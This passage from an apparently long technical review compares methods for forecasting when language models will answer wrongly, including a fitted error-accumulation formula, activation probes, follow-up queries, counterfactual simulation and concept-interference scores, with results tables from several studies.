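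These AUROCs are much higher than PredictaBoard's, even for the predictors that use embeddings, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the questions. Zhou and colleagues mixed questions from 20 benchmarks, some much harder than others. As the pharmacist's two-row table shows, a predictor can get an AUROC well above 0.5 just by recognising which questions come from a harder group. Separating right answers from wrong ones within a single benchmark is harder.

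The gains also depend on the model. For GPT-4o, the demand-based predictor's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, slightly below the two-row table's score. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that their data includes too few combinations of demands and too few very hard questions. They expect broader training data to restore accuracy, but they did not test this.

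### A formula for long repetitive tasks

For some tasks, a forecaster may need to know only the task's length. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied tasks that repeat a simple step many times, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. If each step failed independently with probability r, the chance of completing c steps without an error would be (1 − r)^c. This formula fitted their data badly, and they derived another from four assumptions about how errors arise.

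1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small network that is almost identical to a perfect one, but with slightly wrong parameters.
2. The model writes a wrong token when the difference between its internal result and the perfect one exceeds a threshold.
3. The largest difference during a task has q independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero. These are the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.
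4. The typical size of each component grows in proportion to c. The model gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens, and because it uses the same wrong parameters throughout, these small errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The model completes the task correctly if the largest difference stays below the threshold. The accuracy is therefore

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. An equivalent statement is easier to use: a is the probability that the squares of q random numbers from a standard bell curve add up to less than q/(rc²). The parameter r measures the noise per token, and both r and q depend on the model and the prompt.

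In one of the tasks, the model starts with a number and works through two lists, at each step multiplying by the next number on one list and adding the next number on the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit was r = 0.000057 and q close to 1. With q = 1, the accuracy over c steps is the probability that a single random number lies within 1/(c√r) of zero, which is about 132/c here. For 100 steps the limit is 1.32, which gives an accuracy of 81%. The table compares this with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which r was 0.000096 and q about 14. The percentages are calculated from the fitted formula, not measured.

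| Steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 59% |
| 200 | 49% | 0.3% |

A high q produces a sudden drop, because the sum of many squares varies little relative to its average. Someone who tested Flash only on lists of 50 would see almost no errors and have little warning of the failures at 100.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with the two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in almost every case. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Accuracy fell along the predicted curve even when they gave the models an explicit rule for every move. This suggests that small errors accumulate even when the model doesn't have to work out a solution. Other researchers had suggested that models fail on long versions of the puzzle because their reasoning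 collapses.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where its errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry in a fixed order. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula's curve. This supports their explanation, although the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

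A good fit doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism either, because a version of the formula with a different assumption fitted the data equally well on average. That version assumes that errors at different positions are unrelated, so their typical size grows with the square root of c instead of c. Raju and Netrapalli chose the version that uses c because its values of q were easier to interpret. They also estimated r and q from the same results they compared with the curve, so the tests show that the formula describes how accuracy declines, but they don't show how well results on short tasks would predict results on longer ones.

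The parameters also depend on the prompt. When Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, r fell from 0.022 to 0.004. Flash then did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. A model can avoid these errors by writing a program, which the prompts did not allow. The formula is therefore more useful for studying how errors build up than for predicting how well a model with tools will do arithmetic.

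### Forecasts from the training objective

Researchers can also forecast failures from what a model was trained to do, with no record of its errors. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this would bias models toward likely text even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is a common sequence of words, when the input is common, and when the task appears often in training text.

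In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at common versions of a task than at rare versions that were no more complicated.

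Reasoning models are also trained to give correct answers. In 2024 the same researchers tested an early version of o1 and found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens on likely text. The original forecast was therefore right about the direction of the effect but could not give its size, which changed with the training method. The o1 results also don't show how large the effect is in today's models.

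### How well people predict failures

People make their own forecasts whenever they decide whether to give a task to a model. Early evidence suggested that they do this badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 online quiz by Nicholas Carlini, in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 could answer. They also cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who studied how people generalise from a model's earlier answers to new questions. People overestimated how well the models would do, especially larger models in situations where mistakes had serious consequences.

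One remedy is to tell people where a model tends to fail. In a 2023 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but their accuracy when answering questions with the model's help did not improve. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly distrust the model but not know the answer either.

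They therefore repeated the experiment but asked only whether participants would use the model for each question. Twenty people judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it.

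The study was small, and most participants were doctoral students in language processing or their friends. It had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again.

The lesson also made some forecasts worse. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Each figure is based on few questions. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to apply descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question on the subjects where accuracy fell, which may explain the drop. Unlike a learned error predictor, which applies its rules consistently, a person has to judge which description fits.

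### When the model, the task or its length changes

A record of a model's errors can go out of date when the model is updated. Stringham and colleagues examined results on 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one tests. GPT-3.5-turbo got at least a third of its answers wrong on each of five skills, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o did so on only one skill, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Someone relying on the old list would have avoided using GPT-4o for at least four skills on which it got less than a third of its answers wrong. A warning about particular skills would also be less useful for GPT-4o, because it would cover a much smaller share of the errors.

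Demand ratings are easier to carry over to a new model, because they describe the questions. The forecaster still has to run the new model on rated questions and train a new predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to predictors that share information across many language models, which reduces the number of questions each new model must answer. But the rating scales can become outdated too. The best models that Zhou and colleagues tested answered some questions correctly even at the highest level, and when most questions are easy for a model, their ratings are little help in predicting where it will fail. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, acknowledged in 2026 that much more powerful models and agents had appeared since the first version, and called for newer versions.

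A change of task is harder to handle because the forecaster may not know that the new questions differ in a way that matters. Results on held-out benchmarks suggest that forecasters should use features that describe why a question is hard rather than its topic.

Length causes a different problem for learned predictors. A random forest trained on lists of up to 50 steps gives the same forecast for 100 steps as for 50, because its decision trees cannot distinguish lengths beyond those in the training data. A formula can extrapolate, but only if the model keeps using the same method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition suggest it may not. Checking some answers at the new length is safer. If Flash's accuracy at 100 steps were 59%, as the fitted formula implies, about eight of the first 20 answers would be wrong, enough to reject a forecast based on its nearly perfect record at 50.

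## Head-to-head experiments: does looking inside predict errors better?

Someone with a model's weights can train an error predictor on its activations instead of on the text of the questions, but the extra work is worthwhile only if the predictor catches errors that a simpler method would miss. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that test both kinds of method on the same model's answers to the same questions.

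### Early probes for correctness

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention a model gives to the words that determine the answer. In a question about the year Kobe Bryant was born, those words are his name. Among questions like this, Meta's Llama-2 13B correctly answered 65% of the fifth where the name received the most attention, and 6% of the fifth where it received the least.

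SAT Probe is trained to predict errors from the model's attention weights on the key words in a prompt, taken from every layer. On ten sets of factual questions, with over 40,000 prompts in total, it predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence did, and often slightly worse. Combining the two usually worked best because they missed different errors. For example, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer with high confidence when its attention weights on the key words were almost zero.

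SAT Probe also has advantages that AUROC doesn't measure. With the two smaller models, it could spot likely failures halfway through the computation, which saved about half the running time on those questions. If a question sets two conditions, such as a book by a given author from a given period, SAT Probe can estimate which one the answer fails to meet, while confidence is a single number for the whole answer. However, SAT Probe needs someone to mark the words that set the conditions.

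Other probes use the activations at a chosen token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that information about whether an answer is true is concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer, such as the year in a sentence about someone's birth, and that a model's activations may encode the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. But the signals generalised poorly from one dataset to another, as *Not One Belief* (2026) notes in its review of this work.

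Later results vary widely. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from the activations at the first token of the reply, and found that asking the model directly helped little. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), predictions from activations had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence.

### Asking follow-up questions

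Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested whether a model's replies to questions about its own answer could replace its activations.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask about 50 yes-or-no questions about that answer, such as whether the model thinks it is correct or could explain it.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to "yes" each time.
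4. Add the model's confidence before and after it sees its answer. If the question has fixed options, add the probability of each option too.
5. Train a linear predictor on these numbers, using questions with known answers.

If the provider doesn't reveal output probabilities, the forecaster can ask each follow-up question several times and use the share of "yes" replies instead. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

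Sam and colleagues compared this predictor with a linear probe on the last token's activations. The table gives the AUROC of both methods for two sizes of Llama 3.

| Task | Activations, 8B | Follow-ups, 8B | Activations, 70B | Follow-ups, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search questions | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
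| Common-sense questions | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

With a third model of 3 billion parameters included, the follow-up questions predicted errors better than the probe in 12 of 21 comparisons, including all six on the first two tasks, where the models write their answers freely. The probe was much better at predicting errors in hate speech detection.

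Much of the advantage on free-text answers comes from a single follow-up question. When the 8B model rated its confidence after seeing its own answer to a web search question, that rating alone had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.51 when it gave the rating before seeing the answer. Having the model review its finished answer therefore seems to matter more than asking 50 questions. This makes the comparison less informative about activations, because a probe could read them during the review, and the experiment did not include one that did.

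The method was less impressive on OpenAI's models. On web search questions, its AUROC was 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.71 and 0.69. It did better on contest programming problems, where its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.79, compared with semantic entropy's 0.56.

The method takes little time because the model can answer the follow-up questions in parallel. On the Wikipedia questions, asking all 50 follow-ups took 0.89 seconds per answer with the 8B model, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Asking only five to ten took 0.17 seconds and still gave an AUROC of about 0.9.

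### Why fewer features may generalise better

Sam and colleagues also trained predictors for the 70B model on one set of questions and tested them on another. When trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on web searches, the follow-up predictor had an AUROC of 0.90, while the activation probe had 0.49, no better than guessing. When the training and test sets were swapped, the AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.50. A follow-up predictor trained on one size of Llama 3 also worked on the next size up. An activation probe can't be transferred this way because larger models have more activations per token.

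They attribute this to the small number of features. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. With so many numbers and limited training data, a probe can find combinations that separate right answers from wrong ones by accident, or only for certain topics. A predictor with about 50 features has fewer opportunities to do this. They support the argument with a known limit on a linear predictor's error rate:

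expected error ≤ training error + √((‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of training questions, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is a constant chosen in advance, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With δ at 1%, the follow-up predictor for the 8B model is guaranteed to be right on at least 74% of web search questions. The guarantee for the activation probe is 45%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

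However, this guarantee covers only new questions from the same source, so it can't explain why the predictor works on other datasets. A simpler explanation is that asking a model whether its answer is correct means the same thing on every dataset. When the predictor was trained on questions from web searches and tested on questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUROC was 0.79. The single confidence rating, which requires no training, did almost as well, at 0.78.

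### Finding a value that the model uses

A probe may rely on features that don't affect the model's answer, so those features can stop correlating with correctness when the prompts change. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the activations that hold the intermediate results the model needs.

The simplest example is the question about price ranges. One way to answer it is to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answer "yes" only if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, an intermediate value that determines the answer. Earlier research had proposed and tested this account of how language models do the task.

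Researchers use an interchange intervention to find where a model stores a causal variable. The intervention swaps one internal value between two runs. Suppose the model answers both of these prompts correctly.

| | Range | Price | Above lower limit? | Below upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | $3 to $8 | $5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Run 2 | $3 to $8 | $9 | yes | no | no |

The researchers take the part of run 2's activations that they think holds the upper-limit check, copy it into run 1, and let run 1 continue. If they have the right part, run 1 now answers "no", even though its prompt still gives a price of $5. If the part is irrelevant, run 1 still answers "yes".

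A value is usually spread over many activations, so Huang and colleagues used an automatic search that adjusts a combination of activations until swapping it changes the answers as the account predicts. They ran it on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they located the two checks in layers 8 to 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

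### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Suppose a new prompt uses lira instead of dollars and asks whether a price of 6 lies between 4 and 9. The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model's intermediate values from this prompt still work when copied into familiar prompts.

1. Run the model on the lira prompt and record the part of the activations that holds the upper-limit check.
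2. Copy those values into a dollar prompt that the model answered correctly, such as run 2.
3. Work out what the answer should now be. Since 6 is below 9, the copied check should be "yes", which would change run 2's answer from "no" to "yes".
4. Let the run continue and see whether it gives that answer.
5. Repeat this with other dollar prompts and with the lower-limit check. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

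If the lira sign has disrupted the model's comparison of the numbers, the copied values will be unclear, so many of the swaps will fail. The forecaster should then expect the model to answer the lira prompt incorrectly.

Nobody needs this method to check prices, because a program could answer the price question directly. On other tasks, the forecaster can take the expected result from the model's own answer. If the model replied that a city is in Japan, copying its internal value for the country into prompts about other cities should make it answer "Japan" there too. The method requires prompts that the model answered correctly, but no examples of past errors.

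Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a small classifier on the located activations to tell which value the variable has, such as "yes" or "no" for the upper-limit check. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the more likely value. A score of 98% suggests the model has computed a clear result, while 55% suggests an unclear one that is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The forecaster can calculate this score before the model starts its reply.

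### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with confidence scores and ordinary probes on five tasks, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks were judging prices, finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The researchers changed the prompts for each task in two ways.

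Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. The table shows seven of the changes. Its confidence column gives the best of four versions of the score, chosen after the fact, so it slightly overstates how well confidence performs.

| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
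|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Names: Chinese instead of English | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| Cities: different language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

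The largest gain was on the names task, in which the researchers replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets and the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 on this task, compared with 0.767 for confidence in the first tokens of the reply.

The advantage depends on how much the change disrupts the model. In another test, the prompts for the cities task began with two example cities from the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was still 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score dropped to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

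Looking at causal variables did not always help. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU's subjects, which range from algebra to international law, have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers how the model selects an option, but not how it works out which option is right. Confidence also did better on the longer Harry Potter passages, and on familiar questions about cities it scored 0.84, compared with 0.60 for value probing. On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907.

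Counterfactual simulation also requires the model's weights, an account of how the model does the task, and a set of questions whose shared structure fits that account. Assessing each new answer takes one extra model run for every familiar prompt used in the swaps. Huang and colleagues did not try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

### A replication on computer code

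In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the same ideas on two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, then judged each program correct or incorrect in a single word. The researchers wanted to predict whether each verdict was right. Such predictions would be useful because the verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

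In each model, the researchers searched for six combinations of activations that controlled the verdict. They used these for value probing and for counterfactual simulation, with 16 familiar programs for the swaps. The table shows the AUROC when they trained and tested the predictors on the same programming language (Python, C++ or Java), and when they tested them on a different one.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
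|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, both causal methods performed almost as well when the language changed. Value probing beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 on average, a small but statistically significant lead. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a statistically significant lead.

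Changing the type of problem hurt performance more. When the researchers trained the predictors on contest problems and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. The causal methods also lost their advantage when they had to predict whether the program was correct rather than whether the model's verdict was right.

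Campos and colleagues also found that how well a predictor generalises depends on which features it uses as well as how many. On a new language, value probing scored between 0.70 and 0.75 with the six combinations of Qwen3-Coder's activations that control the verdict, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 with six random combinations.

But features that control a verdict don't always indicate whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the six combinations produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages. A model can reach right and wrong verdicts through the same internal mechanism, so even after confirming the mechanism, a forecaster has to test a causal method on cases with known answers.

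### Recognising hard questions

Like other error predictors, a probe may score well mainly by detecting hard questions. To measure this, Campos and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for programs written for the same problem. When the programming language changed, the predictors of program correctness scored only 0.58 to 0.64 on this measure, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when the researchers pooled all the problems. On familiar languages, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before the model had written any code did as well as one that read them while the model judged the finished program. Such probes can help decide which problems need checking, but they are much less useful for choosing the best of several programs.

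If the probe mostly recognises hard questions, another model's activations might work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each question to all three models, then trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of a different model.

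Across all the test questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. One reason is that any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed can therefore usually predict whether Llama will.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations raised the AUROC by about 0.015 to 0.034 on average across layers, and by as much as 0.08 at the best layer. They gave no advantage on mathematics. The larger Qwen-3-32B showed a similar pattern, with an advantage on two of the three sets of factual questions. The researchers suggest that whether a model remembers a fact depends on that particular model, while the difficulty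 of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem.

This is useful to customers who can't see a commercial model's activations. They could give the same questions to an open model and train a probe on its activations to predict the commercial model's errors. They would still need a record of which questions the commercial model got right, and the probe would probably miss some recall errors specific to the commercial model.

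### What activations add to everything else

Comparisons also depend on how strong the black-box method is. A probe can easily beat a simple confidence score but add almost nothing to a predictor that uses all the information available from outside the model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built such a predictor from the question, the answer's text and format, the output probabilities and the variation between repeated answers. They measured how much adding activations raised its AUROC.

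These experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and the error to predict was an invented number. Adding activations to the black-box predictor raised its AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the other task, which used multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the black-box predictor also used the full text of the reply.

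The activations by themselves predicted errors better on the catalogue task, but they added the least there because the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little to improve. A high AUROC for a probe is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster needs the activations. Li, Ma and Wang also note that the probes of Orgad and colleagues had only a limited advantage over output probabilities on new datasets.

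### Which method suits which change

These results are more consistent than they first appear. On familiar questions, probes often beat simple confidence scores, but a few follow-up questions or a stronger black-box predictor can close much of the gap. A method that checks the steps needed to solve a task can still work when the wording, currency or programming language changes, because those steps stay the same. However, it did so for only one of the two models that judged code.

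A new type of task may require different steps, and none of the internal methods judged code reliably after such a change. The follow-up predictor did transfer between datasets, but both contained factual questions with short answers, so they differed less than programming contests and practical software do.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models could change the comparison, because black-box methods can also use their written reasoning. Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason before judging whether each program in a sample of 498 was correct. The AUROC of its confidence that a program was correct rose from 0.68 to 0.73, still below the trained internal methods, and the reasoning took about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

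*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence in their answers to factual questions was too high, while a linear probe on their activations was well calibrated. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers fitted the probe to answers already marked right or wrong, which tends to produce good calibration on similar questions.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran a more demanding test, using activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. It controlled for question difficulty and for simple signals such as the model's confidence in its tokens. Activations then added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The code probes were weak at this same-question comparison,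 so the usefulness of activations may depend on the model and on when the probe reads them.

Probes also miss some reasoning failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe missed failures more often when the model lacked the capability to solve the problem than when it came close.

The activation experiments described here used models with public weights and at most 70 billion parameters. It is unclear whether looking inside the leading commercial models would help more or less.

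## Experiments that forecast failing situations before any test input is written

Most error forecasts start from a particular question. Counterfactual simulation runs the model on the new prompt, and even an error predictor that works in advance needs the question's text. It is harder to forecast failures without any written examples, by naming the kinds of situation in which they will occur.

Suppose the company behind the pharmacist's model wants to offer it in ten more languages. The model answers 1,000 questions about drugs correctly in English, so there are 10,000 combinations of question and language to check, but the company can afford to translate only 500. If the model fails on 22% of the combinations, a random 500 will contain about 110 failures. A useful forecast would let the company choose 500 that contain many more, before translating any of them.

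### Concepts that interfere with each other

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make this choice from the model's activations. They assume that a network encodes a concept, such as "Spanish" or "capital of Spain", as one or more directions in its activation space. A layer with 3,000 activations per token has room for only 3,000 directions at right angles to each other. A language model must encode far more concepts than that, so some directions have to overlap, which is known as superposition.

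Overlap doesn't have to cause errors, because it is mathematically possible to identify exactly which concepts are active if there are only a few at once and no noise. Lu and colleagues think real models do this imperfectly. When a task needs two concepts whose directions are separated by a small angle, the concepts interfere, and the model may fail even though it can handle each one separately.

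The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a task that involves n directions, a₁ to aₙ, the interference score is

CI = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j other than i

In other words, add up each direction's overlap with all the others, take the largest total and divide it by n.

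A small invented example has three concepts with two activations each instead of thousands: a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3). Each has length 5. The cosine for a and b is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96, so a task that needs both has a score of 0.96/2 = 0.48. The cosine for a and c is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so their score is 0. The higher score forecasts that the model will fail more often on tasks that combine a with b than on tasks that combine a with c. For a task that needs all three, each concept's cosines with the other two add up to 0.96 for a, 1.24 for b and 0.28 for c, and the score is 1.24/3, or about 0.41.

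The researchers find the directions using inputs that each contain one concept. For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they run the model on two simpler prompts, one asking for the author of *1984* and one asking for George Orwell's birth year, and record the activations at the last token of each. They can then calculate the combined question's score without running the model on it.

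Activations also reflect the format and general topic of a prompt, often more strongly than the concept of interest. Suppose the three invented concepts come from prompts of the same type, and that this type adds 10 to the first activation of each. The vectors become (13, 4), (14, 3) and (14, −3). The cosine is now 0.996 for a and b and 0.87 for a and c, so two concepts that were at right angles look almost as close as two that overlap. Lu and colleagues therefore sort the activations into clusters of similar prompts and subtract each cluster's average before measuring any angles.

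Centring is essential because, in their experiment with two-step questions, the clusters differed both in their typical scores and in how often the model was right. When the researchers pooled the questions without centring, high interference appeared to go with right answers instead of wrong ones.

### Testing the interference score

The first test used small networks trained from scratch on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". The networks saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands during training and then had to carry out new combinations. Lu and colleagues set aside the networks that got almost everything right or almost everything wrong. The remaining networks generally failed more often on commands with higher interference.

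They also checked whether the score was just a proxy for how often the concepts had appeared in the training data, alone or together. Interference correlated more strongly with correctness than either count did in 11 of 13 cases, but the correlation was never stronger than −0.28.

In another check, they trained 75 networks on identical data, changing only the random seed. A network's own interference scores predicted its errors better than another network's scores did about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So most of what the score detects seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

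The second test used two-step factual questions and three open-weight language models. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. They scored the rankings with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of failures among the highest-ranked questions, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the overall failure rate.

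| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation with accuracy, bins | Correlation with correctness, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.855 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.902 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.914 | −0.207 |

The correlations across bins are strong because averaging over the questions in each bin removes most of the variation between individual questions. For single questions, a correlation of −0.21 means the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the answer was right. The score is therefore much better for choosing a batch of hard questions than for deciding whether to trust one answer.

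It was less reliable at predicting which whole categories of question would be hard. The correlation between a category's interference and its accuracy was −0.61 for Llama, but weaker and not statistically significant for the other two models.

The third test resembles the company's problem. The researchers took the activations for a fact from an English prompt and the directions for a language from 1,200 passages of ordinary text in that language. With Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting ranking of facts beat a random one in all ten languages tested. In Dutch, where the model failed on 22% of the facts, the PR-AUC was 0.42, so the highest-ranked facts contained roughly twice as many failures as a random selection.

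With Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking was significantly better than random in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were Japanese on Llama-2, where the improvement was not statistically significant, and Chinese on Qwen, where the PR-AUC was 0.226, slightly below the failure rate of 0.237 that a random ranking would be expected to score. The method assumes that a model retrieves a fact in a mostly English form and then expresses it in the other language. Qwen's training data included a lot of Chinese, so the model may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the angle between the English fact and the Chinese language would be irrelevant. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

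The method also needs some test inputs. The researchers chose which layer to read by checking each layer's predictions on a tenth of the combined questions, so a forecaster would have to write and grade some of these questions first.

The biggest weakness is that, for the language models, the experiments mainly compare against the overall failure rate, which any random ordering achieves. A stronger black-box baseline could use the model's confidence on the two simple questions, ask another language model which combinations look hard, or measure accuracy on a few examples from each of the 26 sets of two-step questions. Recognising the harder sets can't fully explain the interference results, since the relationship also held within clusters of similar questions. But the experiments don't show that forecasting failures this well requires the activations.

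### Predicting which rule a model will follow

An older way to identify a failing situation is to study a mechanism by hand and work out what would break it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a language model performs a counting task. The researchers proposed a specific way the model could fail based on its attention patterns, then confirmed it with an input that worked like a visual illusion. This is strong evidence about one mechanism, but finding one failure this way takes a lot of expert work.

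The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues used many more networks and a simpler internal sign, attention that tracks broken nesting on familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with this pattern mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. The absence of the pattern was weaker evidence of failure, because 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule also lacked it.

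Unlike Lu and colleagues, they compared the internal signs with a strong baseline, a predictor based only on how each network was built and trained. Its inputs were the number of layers, the number of attention components per layer, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows how well each method identified the networks that followed the nesting rule.

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar training settings | AUROC, new training settings |
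|---|---|---|
| Attention that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
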